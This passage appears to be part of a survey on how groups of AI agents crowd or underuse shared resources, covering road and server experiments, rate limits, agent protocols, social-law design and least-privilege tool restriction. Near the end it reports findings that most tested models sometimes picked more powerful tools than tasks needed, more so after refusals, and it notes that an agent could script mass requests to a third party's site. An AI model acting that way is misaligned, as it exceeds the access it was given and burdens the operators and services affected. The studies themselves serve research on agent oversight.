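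The rules of the contest partly explain this pattern. When there is only one place and agents expect a crowd, followers stay away but anti-followers make requests, so a few anti-followers are enough to cause an overload. If each agent had independently made a request with a probability of one in seven, about 26% of rounds would have been overloaded, compared with 91.5% for the most elaborate population. That population's followers still "won" about 84% of the time, mostly because staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win.

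When places were plentiful, the same population rarely overloaded the resource, but typically only three or four agents made requests, even when there was room for more. With six places, if each agent independently made a request six times in seven, requests would average six per round and overload the resource about 34% of the time. Counting only overloads therefore makes the sophisticated agents look better than they are, because unused places are also a loss.

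### When agents leave capacity unused

A quota stops agents from overloading a server, but it doesn't send the excess jobs to another server with room. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* examined this in November 2026 with 16 agents, each with one job to finish before a deadline. Each of two servers accepted a fixed number of jobs per round, chosen at random if too many arrived. Server A had room for six jobs and Server B for two. Server A had recovered from a failure, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable.

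The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In one test, the researchers sent every job to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. The two models tested never tried A in 1,152 decisions when their instructions did not explain that a failed server could recover. A more detailed status report also mattered. With both the explanation and that report, GPT-6 Luna chose A 58% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99% of the time.

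In the next test, the nine remaining agents saw a record of one successful job at A and had one round left before the deadline. They could complete at most eight jobs. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A, so about six jobs succeeded and B went almost unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, and its groups completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently picked A with 74% probability, the groups would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

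Crowding onto A was against each agent's own interest. With all nine at A, each had a six-in-nine chance of success, but one that switched to B would have been certain to succeed. The agents failed to coordinate, and banning A would have made the problem much worse. Telling Haiku how many agents were competing had no effect. Telling Luna helped with one version of the status report but hurt with another.

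The idle server did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had one more round to try, because refused jobs could still finish on time. A quota is therefore less harmful to work that can wait than to work with a tight deadline, where one refusal may leave no time to try again.

### Limits on offer for AI agents

Model providers already limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token-bucket system that applies to a whole organisation. In late 2026, the limits for standard customers ranged by usage tier from 4,000 to 13,000 requests per minute for Claude Opus 5.5, and from $500 to $200,000 in spending per month. An organisation's agents share its allowance, so running more of them does not increase it. The organisation can also set a cap for each of its teams, but the overall limit still applies even if the team caps add up to more.

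These limits manage capacity and misuse on Anthropic's own service. They cap each customer's use, but each new customer gets a separate allowance. They also count only calls to the model, not what the agent does elsewhere. An agent could use one call to write a script that sends a thousand requests to someone else's website.

Operators can set their own limits at a gateway, a program such as Envoy that their agents' outgoing requests pass through. A shared limit there covers every agent behind the gateway, so it can protect a database that all of an operator's agents use, but it has no effect on other operators' agents.

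In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose attaching limits to each task. A contract specifies the input, the output, the tools the agent may use, budgets for resources such as web searches and tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), a time limit, what counts as success, and when to stop. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own. Their motivating example is two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

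In the main test, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without one, the pair had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Use without a contract varied so much that a few very long runs probably account for a large part of this reduction. The success rate fell from 60.0% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems). The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in the success rate.

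Enforcement also lags behind token use, because the system can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. In another test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. Contracts therefore work best against loops of many calls.

Ye and Tan also compared eight popular toolkits for building agents. All of them can cap an agent's steps and stop it after a set time, and all offer at least partial rate limiting. Like contracts, these controls protect the operator's budget and limit a single deployment. One of Ye and Tan's sample budgets allows ten web searches, so a thousand deployments with that budget could still send 10,000 searches to the same site at once.

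A limit on one service can still sometimes protect the whole population. In the two-server version of the road game, an agent can also do either stage in 210 seconds on its own machine, and the total waiting time depends only on how many agents use each server. If each server admits 10 or 11 agents, the total is 5,360 seconds, the lowest possible, even though the connector that caused the loss is still available. Each provider has to know how slow its users' alternatives are, but not that the connector exists.

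The quotas don't determine which agents wait. With ten places on each server, two agents could get places on both and finish in 200 seconds, while the other 16 get one place each and finish in 310. If ten agents instead got places on both servers, they would finish in 200 seconds and the other eight in 420.

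## Shared interfaces and what agents are told

A quota blocks requests after agents have sent them. An interface, meaning the operations and message formats an agent uses to reach a service, limits agents earlier because they can't send a request that the interface has no way to express. Suppose a charging network takes bookings through a form with fields for one car and one time slot. An agent can't book ten slots in one request or offer another driver a swap, even though no rule forbids it, because the form has no field for either. If the agent leaves out the car, the request is invalid. If the form shows only free slots, the agent can't see how many others are about to book. What agents see can greatly affect what they do. For example, the format of GPT-4o's history changed how often it crossed the bridge.

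### What the agent protocols constrain

The current version of MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, dates from July 2026. The next is due in March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Under the specification's rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an agent's software requests a server's list of tools. Each entry has a name and a schema, which sets out the inputs a call may contain. The server returns an error if the agent calls an unknown tool or sends an invalid input.

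A server can therefore impose a uniform ban on a tool by removing it from the list and refusing further calls to it. It can also limit the size of a single call, for example with a schema that allows at most 100 records. The list may differ between callers with different permissions, but otherwise it must not vary between connections.

A tool's definition has no field for a limit on total use. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls but lets each server decide how strict the limit is and which callers share it. A server can state its limit only as free text, in a tool's description or an error message. The July version makes limits easier to enforce. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can count calls to each tool without reading the rest of the message.

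The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that delegate work to one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has each agent publish a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Other agents can send it messages, follow or cancel the resulting tasks, and list their own tasks. They can't send more messages about a task once it has ended. Agents don't have to reveal their plans, memory or tools. Each agent sees only the tasks it has permission to see, which protects privacy but hides how much work others have queued.

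A2A also leaves collective limits to other software. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends separate management tools for rate limits and quotas. One such tool, described in MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy*, gives each key its own token budget, so the total budget grows with the number of keys. On AWS, a caller gets the same "Rate limit exceeded" message whether the service is slowing the caller's requests or a quota has run out.

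Developers could add a standard field for collective limits to the A2A protocol, because agents can list the protocol extensions they support (Google Cloud, *Package lf.a2a.v1*). But they would also have to define what the limit covers. According to Ghumare (2026, *A2A v1.0*), the protocol has no standard registry of agents and describes skills only by names, tags and examples. A limit on all translation requests, for example, would have no agreed list of translation agents to apply to.

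Neither protocol currently has a standard way to state a limit on collective use. A provider that wants agents to use a service less when it is busy has to tell them so in words, and it is hard to predict how they will respond.

### How one sentence filled a road

Ezaki and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days, along with any broadcast sent that day. In every prompt, the researchers asked the agent to consider how others might react to the same information. They compared four conditions, with ten runs of 60 days each.

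| Daily broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 54% | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 4% | 95 |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents left the crowded road each day and crowded the other one. With the tip and the warning, nearly all of them stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. In a sample of 2,750 reasons agents gave for their choices, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion. The agents apparently stayed to avoid a rush to the emptier road, which never came because nearly all of them stayed. But the stated reasons may not reflect how the model chose.

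The researchers continued the ten runs with the warning to day 100, but none of the groups corrected the mistake. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average trip only to 86 minutes. Adding them to the plain tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

Changing the message helped. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31, nearly all the agents took the empty road, and trips that day still took 94 to 100 minutes. The agents then spread out, and the average trip over days 36 to 50 took 67 to 74 minutes. Replacing travel times with the tip and warning raised the average from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96. Both changes altered the whole broadcast, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the warning.

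### Why closing a road would not help

The crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one agent switched alone, it would be the fourth on the other road, and its trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. The only equilibrium in which no agent randomises is the 25–25 split, because at any other split an agent on the busier road gains by switching.

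Each agent would already benefit from taking the empty road, so there is no harmful option to remove. As with the 17–1 split in the road game, closing either road would put everyone on the other and make every trip take 100 minutes. A toll on the crowded road might also do little, because these agents already ignore a saving of 69 minutes.

An operator also has a reason to fix this failure on its own, because an agent that took the empty road would serve its user much better. In a Braess-like loss, it has no such reason. But if every operator installed the same fix here, the crowd could move to the other road.

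### Warning only some agents

In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to some agents and the previous day's travel times to the rest. Crowding fell when only a minority received the warning.

| Agents warned (of 20) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the previously emptier road, compared with about 4% of those that see the warning. If a share *w* of agents sees the warning and the rest see travel times, the fraction of all agents choosing that road is 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.04*w*, which equals one half when *w* is about 0.3. This calculation gives roughly the right number of agents to warn, but it underestimates how unbalanced the roads remain.

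A provider would have to know how each kind of agent responds before choosing that share. Sending everyone the plain tip worked about as well in the groups of 50, with an average trip of 64 minutes.

### Other models

The warning had much weaker effects on two other model families. It lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither became stuck on one road. Both already tended to avoid the emptier road when they saw only the tip, which they followed in about a quarter of their choices. The warning reduced this to 13%.

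Reasoning before choosing helped one model and hurt another. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with about 92 without reasoning. The newer GPT-6 Luna did not get stuck without reasoning, but at its default medium reasoning effort it got stuck in all ten runs, five with the warning and five with only the tip, and its trips averaged around 90 minutes. A provider that tested a message on one model could therefore see a very different result after operators upgraded.

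### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus for shorter trips. Half the groups saw travel times, and the other half saw the tip and warning. Trips averaged 62 minutes under both messages, about the same as if players had chosen by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

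People's differing habits may have kept the roads balanced. When asked how they usually responded to the warning message, 38 people said they took the road that looked faster, while 47 said they took the other road because they expected others to switch. Among the GPT agents, 98 of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with only 11 of 120 people.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The first and last rows of the table come from the separate people-only and agent-only groups.

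| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, people (minutes) | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

With 15 agents in the group, people learned to take the road the agents avoided, and took it 91% of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The observed average was 71 minutes, so it was almost as low as the people could make it. They managed this without knowing how many agents there were. Their guesses of the agents' share of the group averaged between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was a quarter or three quarters.

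A provider that looked only at the overall average would see no problem with 10 agents, although the agents' trips were already 9 minutes longer than people's. With 15, an agent that switched alone would cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44. If this happened in deployment, users who delegated the choice would wait while people who chose for themselves got through quickly. Ezaki and colleagues did not test that directly, because their agents had no real users.

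### When learning about a route makes trips longer

Information can also harm agents that respond to it sensibly. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models traffic in which each group of drivers knows only some of the roads and can use only routes made up of those. At equilibrium, no driver can shorten their trip by switching to another route they know. The paradox occurs when a group learns about more roads and its own trips get longer as a result. An agent's list of tools similarly limits its options, because the agent can't call a tool it doesn't know about.

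Suppose, for example, that the bridge in the 18-agent road game is open but only 10 agents know about it. Those 10 cross it at a cost of 280 each, while the other 8 split between the ordinary routes at a cost of 350 each. When the 8 find out, they cross too, and every agent's cost becomes 360, which is 10 more than the 8 had before. If only one of the 8 had found out, its cost would have fallen to 290, so each agent still has reason to look for new routes.

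The informational paradox can occur in more networks than the ordinary paradox can. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a network is safe from the informational paradox, whatever the delays, only if it consists of sections joined end to end, where every route through a section has at least one road that no other route through that section uses. They expect few real networks to meet this condition.

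The paradox can even occur in a network with no cross-link, where Milchtaich's result rules out an ordinary Braess paradox. Suppose 180 agents can take either a direct road or a trip in two stages, with two roads to choose from at each stage:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, road A | number of agents on it |
| Stage 1, road B | 90 |
| Stage 2, road C | number of agents on it |
| Stage 2, road D | 90 |
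| Direct road | 90 + number of agents on it |

The agents form three groups of 60, which know different roads.

| Group | Roads it knows at first | Trip before group 1 learns about C | Trip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 150 | 160 |
| 2 | B, C, direct | 150 | 170 |
| 3 | A, D, direct | 150 | 170 |

At first, group 1 takes A and D, group 2 takes B and C, and group 3 takes the direct road. Once group 1 learns about C, all its members switch from D to C. This pushes 40 agents from group 2 onto the direct road, which pushes 20 agents from group 3 onto A, where they slow group 1 down. Each agent takes the fastest route it knows, but all three groups end up with longer trips.

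Keeping some agents uninformed can work like a quota. Telling only two agents about the bridge has the same effect as limiting it to two agents. An MCP server could do something similar by showing a tool only to callers with a certain permission. Operators without that permission would still gain by getting it, so the server would also have to refuse calls from agents that lacked it.

### Steering agents with recommendations

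A provider could instead leave every route visible and recommend different ones to different agents. For example, it could direct 25 agents to each of the two identical roads described by Ezaki and colleagues. If the others followed the advice, each agent would do best by following it too.

Honest advice can't keep a self-interested agent off the bridge, which is its best route whatever the others do. Carissimo and colleagues found a way to steer agents that are still learning this. Their agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps an estimate of how well each action pays. The method works as follows:

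1. A recommender sends each agent a signal in every round. The signal need not name a route and could be a colour.
2. Each agent keeps a separate set of estimates for each signal, and usually takes the route that looks best under the signal it has just received.
3. The recommender reads every agent's estimates and chooses signals to shift their choices and later estimates towards the ordinary routes.
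4. The agents take their routes and update their estimates, and the recommender chooses new signals.

More signals give the recommender more ways to influence an agent. If each signal independently has a probability *p* of making a particular route look best, the probability that none of *m* signals does so is (1 − *p*)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

Carissimo and colleagues tested this with 100 to 900 agents on a Braess network where the average trip takes 2 units of time if everyone crosses and 1.5 under the best arrangement. With 93 signals, the average came very close to 1.5. With only three, the final result was about the same as with no recommendations. Random signals always did worst, and with three random signals, the agents ended up at the bad equilibrium.

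The method depends on agents believing that crossing the bridge is worse than it is. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as in effect tricking them, and warn that a recommender could use the same technique for other goals. Their main experiments also let the recommender read every agent's estimates, which the provider of a public service could not do with strangers' agents. Recommendations are therefore a more practical remedy for miscoordination than for a Braess-like loss.

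### Common rules and different inputs

People and GPT agents chose from the same roads after reading the same warning, but only the GPT agents crowded onto one road. A shared message can therefore cause crowding only if its readers respond in the same way, which is likely when they run on the same model. Even then the wording matters, because the same GPT agents stayed close to balance when they read the plain tip.

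Shared reports of demand can also make agents move together. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna chose between two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. Both servers worked throughout. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, they all chose the larger one. The ten it refused all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all switched back. When the researchers hid the counts, refused agents mostly tried the larger server again, and jobs finished sooner.

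Giving agents different inputs can keep them from all making the same choice, without changing the rules. The researchers tried this on the nine agents that had one round left and room for eight jobs. They added an unexplained random number to each prompt.

| Number in the prompt | Jobs completed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
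| Different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The last two rows use the same prompts and differ only in how the prompts are grouped. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing different servers more often.

Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose the larger server, and GPT-6 Luna nearly always did. But when the prompt explicitly told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use the smaller server and all others to use the larger, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25. More than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also used the smaller server.

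A common interface suits this kind of remedy. One provider can send every agent the same rule and give each a different number, whereas separate operators would first have to agree on a rule. The provider can also count requests in one place and withdraw a harmful tool from every agent at once. But a badly worded message reaches them all too, and in the road experiment a single sentence added 30 minutes to the average trip.

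Some features of an interface may make similar agents act more alike. MCP recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, which lets clients reuse a stored list. If a model tends to pick the first suitable tool, agents running it will tend to choose the same one even when others would do. Shuffling the list would spread agents across the tools but make stored lists less useful. Giving each agent a private number to choose by could spread them out without changing the list, provided the model uses the number.

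Using a wider range of models might also help, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models under the same warning. In Johnson's contest, mixed populations overloaded scarce resources more often than simpler ones did. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing messages on whole populations. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss the problem, because a single driver has good reason to avoid a road that many others are about to take.

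## What restrictions cost the individual agent and its user

When the bridge is closed, each of the 18 agents still has two other routes to its destination, but many tools have no substitute. An agent with read-only access can't delete old backups when its user asks, even if limiting every agent to read-only access would relieve an overloaded storage service. A designer therefore needs to know which goals a restriction makes impossible as well as how much congestion it removes.

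The first full treatment of this trade-off was Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), which developed a model they had first presented in 1992. They imagined a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. The alternative was a social law, a set of restrictions designed in advance so that every agent that obeys them can still reach its goals.

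### When a law is useful

The designer first lists the situations that agents may start from or want to reach, such as standing at a particular shelf. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it has a plan to get from any of these situations to any other. The plan must work whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law too.

Each ban makes the other agents more predictable, but it also rules out some of an agent's own plans. If robots must keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions and can all still reach their destinations. Banning all movement would also prevent collisions, but no robot would reach its destination.

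The rule that gives an agent the best guarantee may not be the one that gives the best equilibrium. In the road game, an agent that crosses the open bridge never needs more than 360 minutes, because each congestible road carries at most 18 agents. With the bridge closed, all the others might pick the same route as the agent, and its trip would then take 390 minutes. So closing the bridge improves the equilibrium but worsens the agent's guarantee. Sending nine agents along each route would guarantee 300 minutes, but Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that the same constraints apply to every agent, which excludes such a split.

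### Traffic rules for mobile robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz applied the idea to robots that move around a square grid. Their simplest law makes every robot keep moving along one fixed tour of the whole grid. The robots never collide and need no sensors, but they have no choice in how they move. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a position next to it.

Another of their laws also works without sensors. Robots start near the bottom right corner and take any shortest path to the top left corner, staying off the top row until they get there. They then return along the top row and down the right-hand edge. On the way to the top left corner, a robot moves only up or left, so each step brings it one step closer. Two robots that set out at different times therefore stay at different distances from the corner and can't collide. A robot can reach any position within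 about 4*n* steps, or 400 on the same grid. This law gives robots more freedom than the fixed tour and lowers the maximum number of steps by a factor of about 25, although a robot with several errands may need more than one circuit.

Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can follow a more flexible law, with one-way lanes and priority at junctions for whichever robot arrives first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of length *n* takes about three times as long. Most of the delay comes from a planned pause, during which a robot can switch off its engine, so a long trip uses hardly any extra energy.

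Without the pause, the trip takes about *c* times as long as it would if the robot were alone, where *c* is the time a robot needs for its first step after a stop. If *c* is 1.5, the trip takes only about 50% longer. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that restart quickly might be more worthwhile than giving them an elaborate way to communicate.

### Why a useful law can be hard to find

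Finding a useful law for a general society of agents is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from actions that work only if the law bans other actions.

The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle. Each line lists three statements, such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false", and the task is to choose truth values that make at least one statement on every line correct. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn each line into a checkpoint that an agent must pass by taking the action for any one of the three statements. But the action for "*x* is true" works only if the law bans the action for "*x* is false", and vice versa. A law that gets the agent past every checkpoint therefore solves the puzzle.

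The problem becomes tractable if an agent has few choices in each situation and three other conditions hold:

- The number of situations that agents must be able to reach is fixed.
- Agents have plans that pass through a predictable sequence of situations.
- Those plans are short.

If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable if an agent's state splits into a few parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part. Some software platforms may nearly meet this condition, since a limit on searches rarely changes what happens when an agent edits a file.

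Richer rules don't necessarily make the search harder. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024), a ban can depend on conditions written in a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve, and the search problem remains NP-complete.

### Few bans or easy rules

A society may have many useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) offers two ways to choose among them. One is minimality, which goes back to *Minimal Social Laws* (1998). A useful law is minimal if no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. Agents under a minimal law have more options left when their goals or surroundings change.

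Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's example is a ring of stations on an assembly line, where vehicles can move forward, move backward or wait. If all vehicles must always move forward, they never collide and each eventually reaches every station. But on a ring of 100 stations, a vehicle that needs the station just behind it has to make 99 moves. A minimal law has only two bans:

- A vehicle may not wait if there is another vehicle directly behind it.
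- A vehicle may move backward only if the two stations behind it are free.

On a clear track, the same vehicle now needs one move. But this requires every vehicle to have sensors that reach two stations behind it, and a faulty sensor could cause a collision.

The other criterion, simplicity, concerns how many kinds of situation an agent has to tell apart. One law is simpler than another if it merges situations that the other treats differently. "Always move forward" is the simplest possible law because the same rule applies everywhere. The minimal law requires vehicles to distinguish three kinds of situation.

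On this ring, no useful law is both simple and minimal. Any law that distinguishes situations can be simplified to "always move forward". Any law with one rule for all situations can be relaxed, for instance by letting a vehicle wait when nobody is directly behind it. The two criteria don't always conflict, since a close variant of the grid law that sends robots up and left meets both.

A rule that lets deployed agents use a connector only while fewer than ten jobs are in its queue allows more than a ban does. But an agent that can't see the queue can't follow this rule, so the provider has to check the queue itself or use a blunter rule.

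Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a law would remain useful if a single ban were lifted. The newly allowed action may put another agent in surroundings it doesn't fully know, which makes it hard to tell whether that agent could still find a way to its goal. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also give a fast method for cases where each agent only needs to keep one fixed plan.

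### Putting a price on a ban

Minimality counts every lost option equally, even though a smoking ban burdens only smokers. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) instead assigns a cost to each combination of agent and banned action. In its example of two vehicles meeting at a crossing, holding back the ambulance has a cost of 100, while holding back the other vehicle has a cost of 1.

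The best rule depends on how the designer adds up the costs of restrictions. A traffic light that stops each vehicle in turn costs 50.5 per step on average. Always stopping the ordinary vehicle lowers the average to 1, but that vehicle never gets across. The designer can instead look at the highest cost in any one step. A short lockdown during a pandemic has a high peak cost but a low average cost. Alechina and colleagues prove that a rule with the lowest possible average cost may not exist, because it might need unlimited memory of past events.

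Designers also have to learn what the costs are. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, point out that agents know their own costs and may misreport them. Even an honest report depends on which comparison the agent is asked to make. If the other agents stay off the bridge anyway, an agent loses 110 minutes by being barred from it, but a ban on everyone saves that agent 60 minutes compared with leaving the bridge open to all.

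Wu and colleagues propose an auction in which agents report their costs and the designer pays them for the actions it bans. The payments make honest reporting the best strategy, but somebody has to fund them. The method also assumes that every ban costs a given agent the same amount, which fits poorly for an agent that could easily give up nine of its tools but can't work without the tenth.

In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012) look for the law that changes existing practice least, arguing that people will accept it more readily. Counting the actions a law removes is a crude measure of change. In their example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. A ban on lending it directly to one of the teachers removes an action but hardly matters, because another teacher can hand it over.

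They therefore suggest listing the features a law should preserve and ranking them by importance. A law under which the laptop might never return to the administrator would count as a larger change than one that cut off the director. A provider could likewise list the jobs that must remain possible.

Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, compare what an agent gains from a law with what it loses. They calculate what the agent could earn under the law if it were alone, and then what share of this it would keep if every agent planned as though it were alone. They multiply the two numbers because the share by itself makes strict laws look good. With a speed limit of 10 miles per hour, for example, autonomous cars would keep nearly everything they could earn alone, but that amount would be small.

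The road game shows the problem with looking only at the share. With the bridge open, an agent needs 20 minutes if it travels alone and 360 if every agent plans as though it were alone, which is 18 times as long. With the bridge closed, it needs 220 minutes alone and 390 in the worst case, which is less than twice as long. Closing the bridge greatly improves the ratio but makes the worst case 30 minutes longer.

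Fernandez and colleagues also tested a "go slow" law on two simulated agents that share a narrow grid. A fast move carries a penalty of 1 but may slip into the wrong square, a slow move carries a penalty of 2 and never slips, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. When slips were possible, the law helped agents that passed each other in opposite lanes. When the agents swapped corners with no rule about direction, the law only added to their penalties, because they could still meet head-on. Adding a rule that everyone moves clockwise made going slow worthwhile on short grids but not on long ones.

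### Agents that need the banned action

A ban can help most agents and still stop a few from doing their jobs at all. In the two-server version of the road game, a connector lets agents use a server for both stages of a job. Suppose that 16 of the 18 agents can do one stage on their own machines, but the other two run on machines too small for either stage. Those two need both servers, so they couldn't do their jobs if the connector were banned.

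| Rule | Time for the 16 other agents (seconds) | Time for the two that need both servers |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 360 | 360 |
| Connector banned for everyone | 290 | never finish |
| Ban with an exemption for the two | 310 | 200 |
| Two permits drawn by lot, neither won by the two | 180 for two agents, 300 for fourteen | never finish |

The uniform ban saves 16 agents 70 seconds each and blocks the other two. A provider that averages only finished jobs would prefer the ban to the exemption (290 seconds against 298), because that average leaves out the blocked jobs. If the provider instead counts each blocked job as a delay, the exemption gives a lower average once that delay exceeds 360 seconds. Above 920 seconds, having no restriction also gives a lower average than the ban.

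An exemption works only if the provider can tell who needs it. Any of the other 16 agents could cut its time from 310 seconds to 210 by falsely claiming a small machine, but if all of them did so, every job would take 360 seconds, as it would with no restriction. Even with some false claims, everyone can still finish sooner than with no restriction. If ten agents use the connector and the rest are evenly split, those ten finish in 280 seconds and the others in 350.

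Permits cap the number of users regardless of what agents say they need, but allocating permits by lottery ignores need. If two of 18 agents need a permit and two permits are drawn, there is a 78% chance that neither goes to an agent that needs one. If the provider draws again each round, each agent wins once in nine rounds on average, which is enough for a job that can wait.

Selling the permits would direct them towards urgent jobs, since most agents would save only about two minutes with one. But as with tolls, an operator with little money may go without, however badly it needs the tool. Security researchers have proposed similar schemes for access to computer systems, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes several that charge more for riskier access or give each user a budget.

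Individual restrictions go further by fitting the actions each agent may take to its task. The provider could give eight agents access to only one server, eight to only the other and two to both. The times would be the same as under the exemption, but the agents would not have to divide themselves evenly. However, the provider has to know what every agent is trying to do, and it gains the power to decide which agents get the fast route. Rotating the assignments, as Alechina and colleagues' rules can, would spread the burden among the agents that have a choice.

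### Measured effects on language-model agents

Most recent measurements of what agents lose under restrictions come from computer security, where the aim is to give an agent no more access than its task needs. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing an agent's tools on 325 benchmark tasks. The results are averages over four older models, including GPT-4o.

| How the tools were chosen | Average number of tools left | Tasks completed |
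|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% |
| Roles derived from records of past calls | 21.4 | 64.2% |
| High-risk tools disabled | 17.4 | 70.9% |
| Hand-written policies for each type of task | 14.0 | 76.3% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% |

The number of tools removed is a poor predictor of how much performance falls. PRISM left agents with the fewest tools, but performance fell by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Roles based on past calls left agents with more than twice as many tools, but performance fell by 15.2 points because these roles removed rarely used tools that some tasks require.

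PRISM removes tools in a simulated environment, reruns the task and checks whether the agent still succeeds. It uses 512 such runs per benchmark to learn to predict which sets of tools are enough. It then groups similar tasks into about seven roles and assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description.

In one case, agents had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. They used a command-line tool in 31% of runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because they could read copies of the logs elsewhere. Removing the tool for reading those copies cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. A provider that consulted only its records of tool use could easily ban the wrong tool.

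Luo and colleagues also mention a few cases in which giving an agent more tools made it less successful, because it had more to choose from. In such cases, a restriction could benefit an agent even when it acts alone.

Restrictions also take up users' time. When PRISM couldn't tell which of two roles fitted a task, it granted only the tools both roles shared and asked the user to approve the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions, and Luo and colleagues expect it to become more common as new kinds of task appear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations should count such burdens, along with delays and wrongly refused requests, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

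Agents may also respond to a refusal by doing something worse. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes picked a more powerful tool than the task needed, and did this much more often after other tools had failed. If agents treat a refused request like any other failure, limiting one tool could lead them to use another that puts more load on the system.

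Training might reduce this. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the access its task required. In a test on 400 tasks, the model exceeded that access 7 percentage points less often and kept its earlier capabilities. Tu and Tu regard such training as an addition to permission checks, not a replacement.

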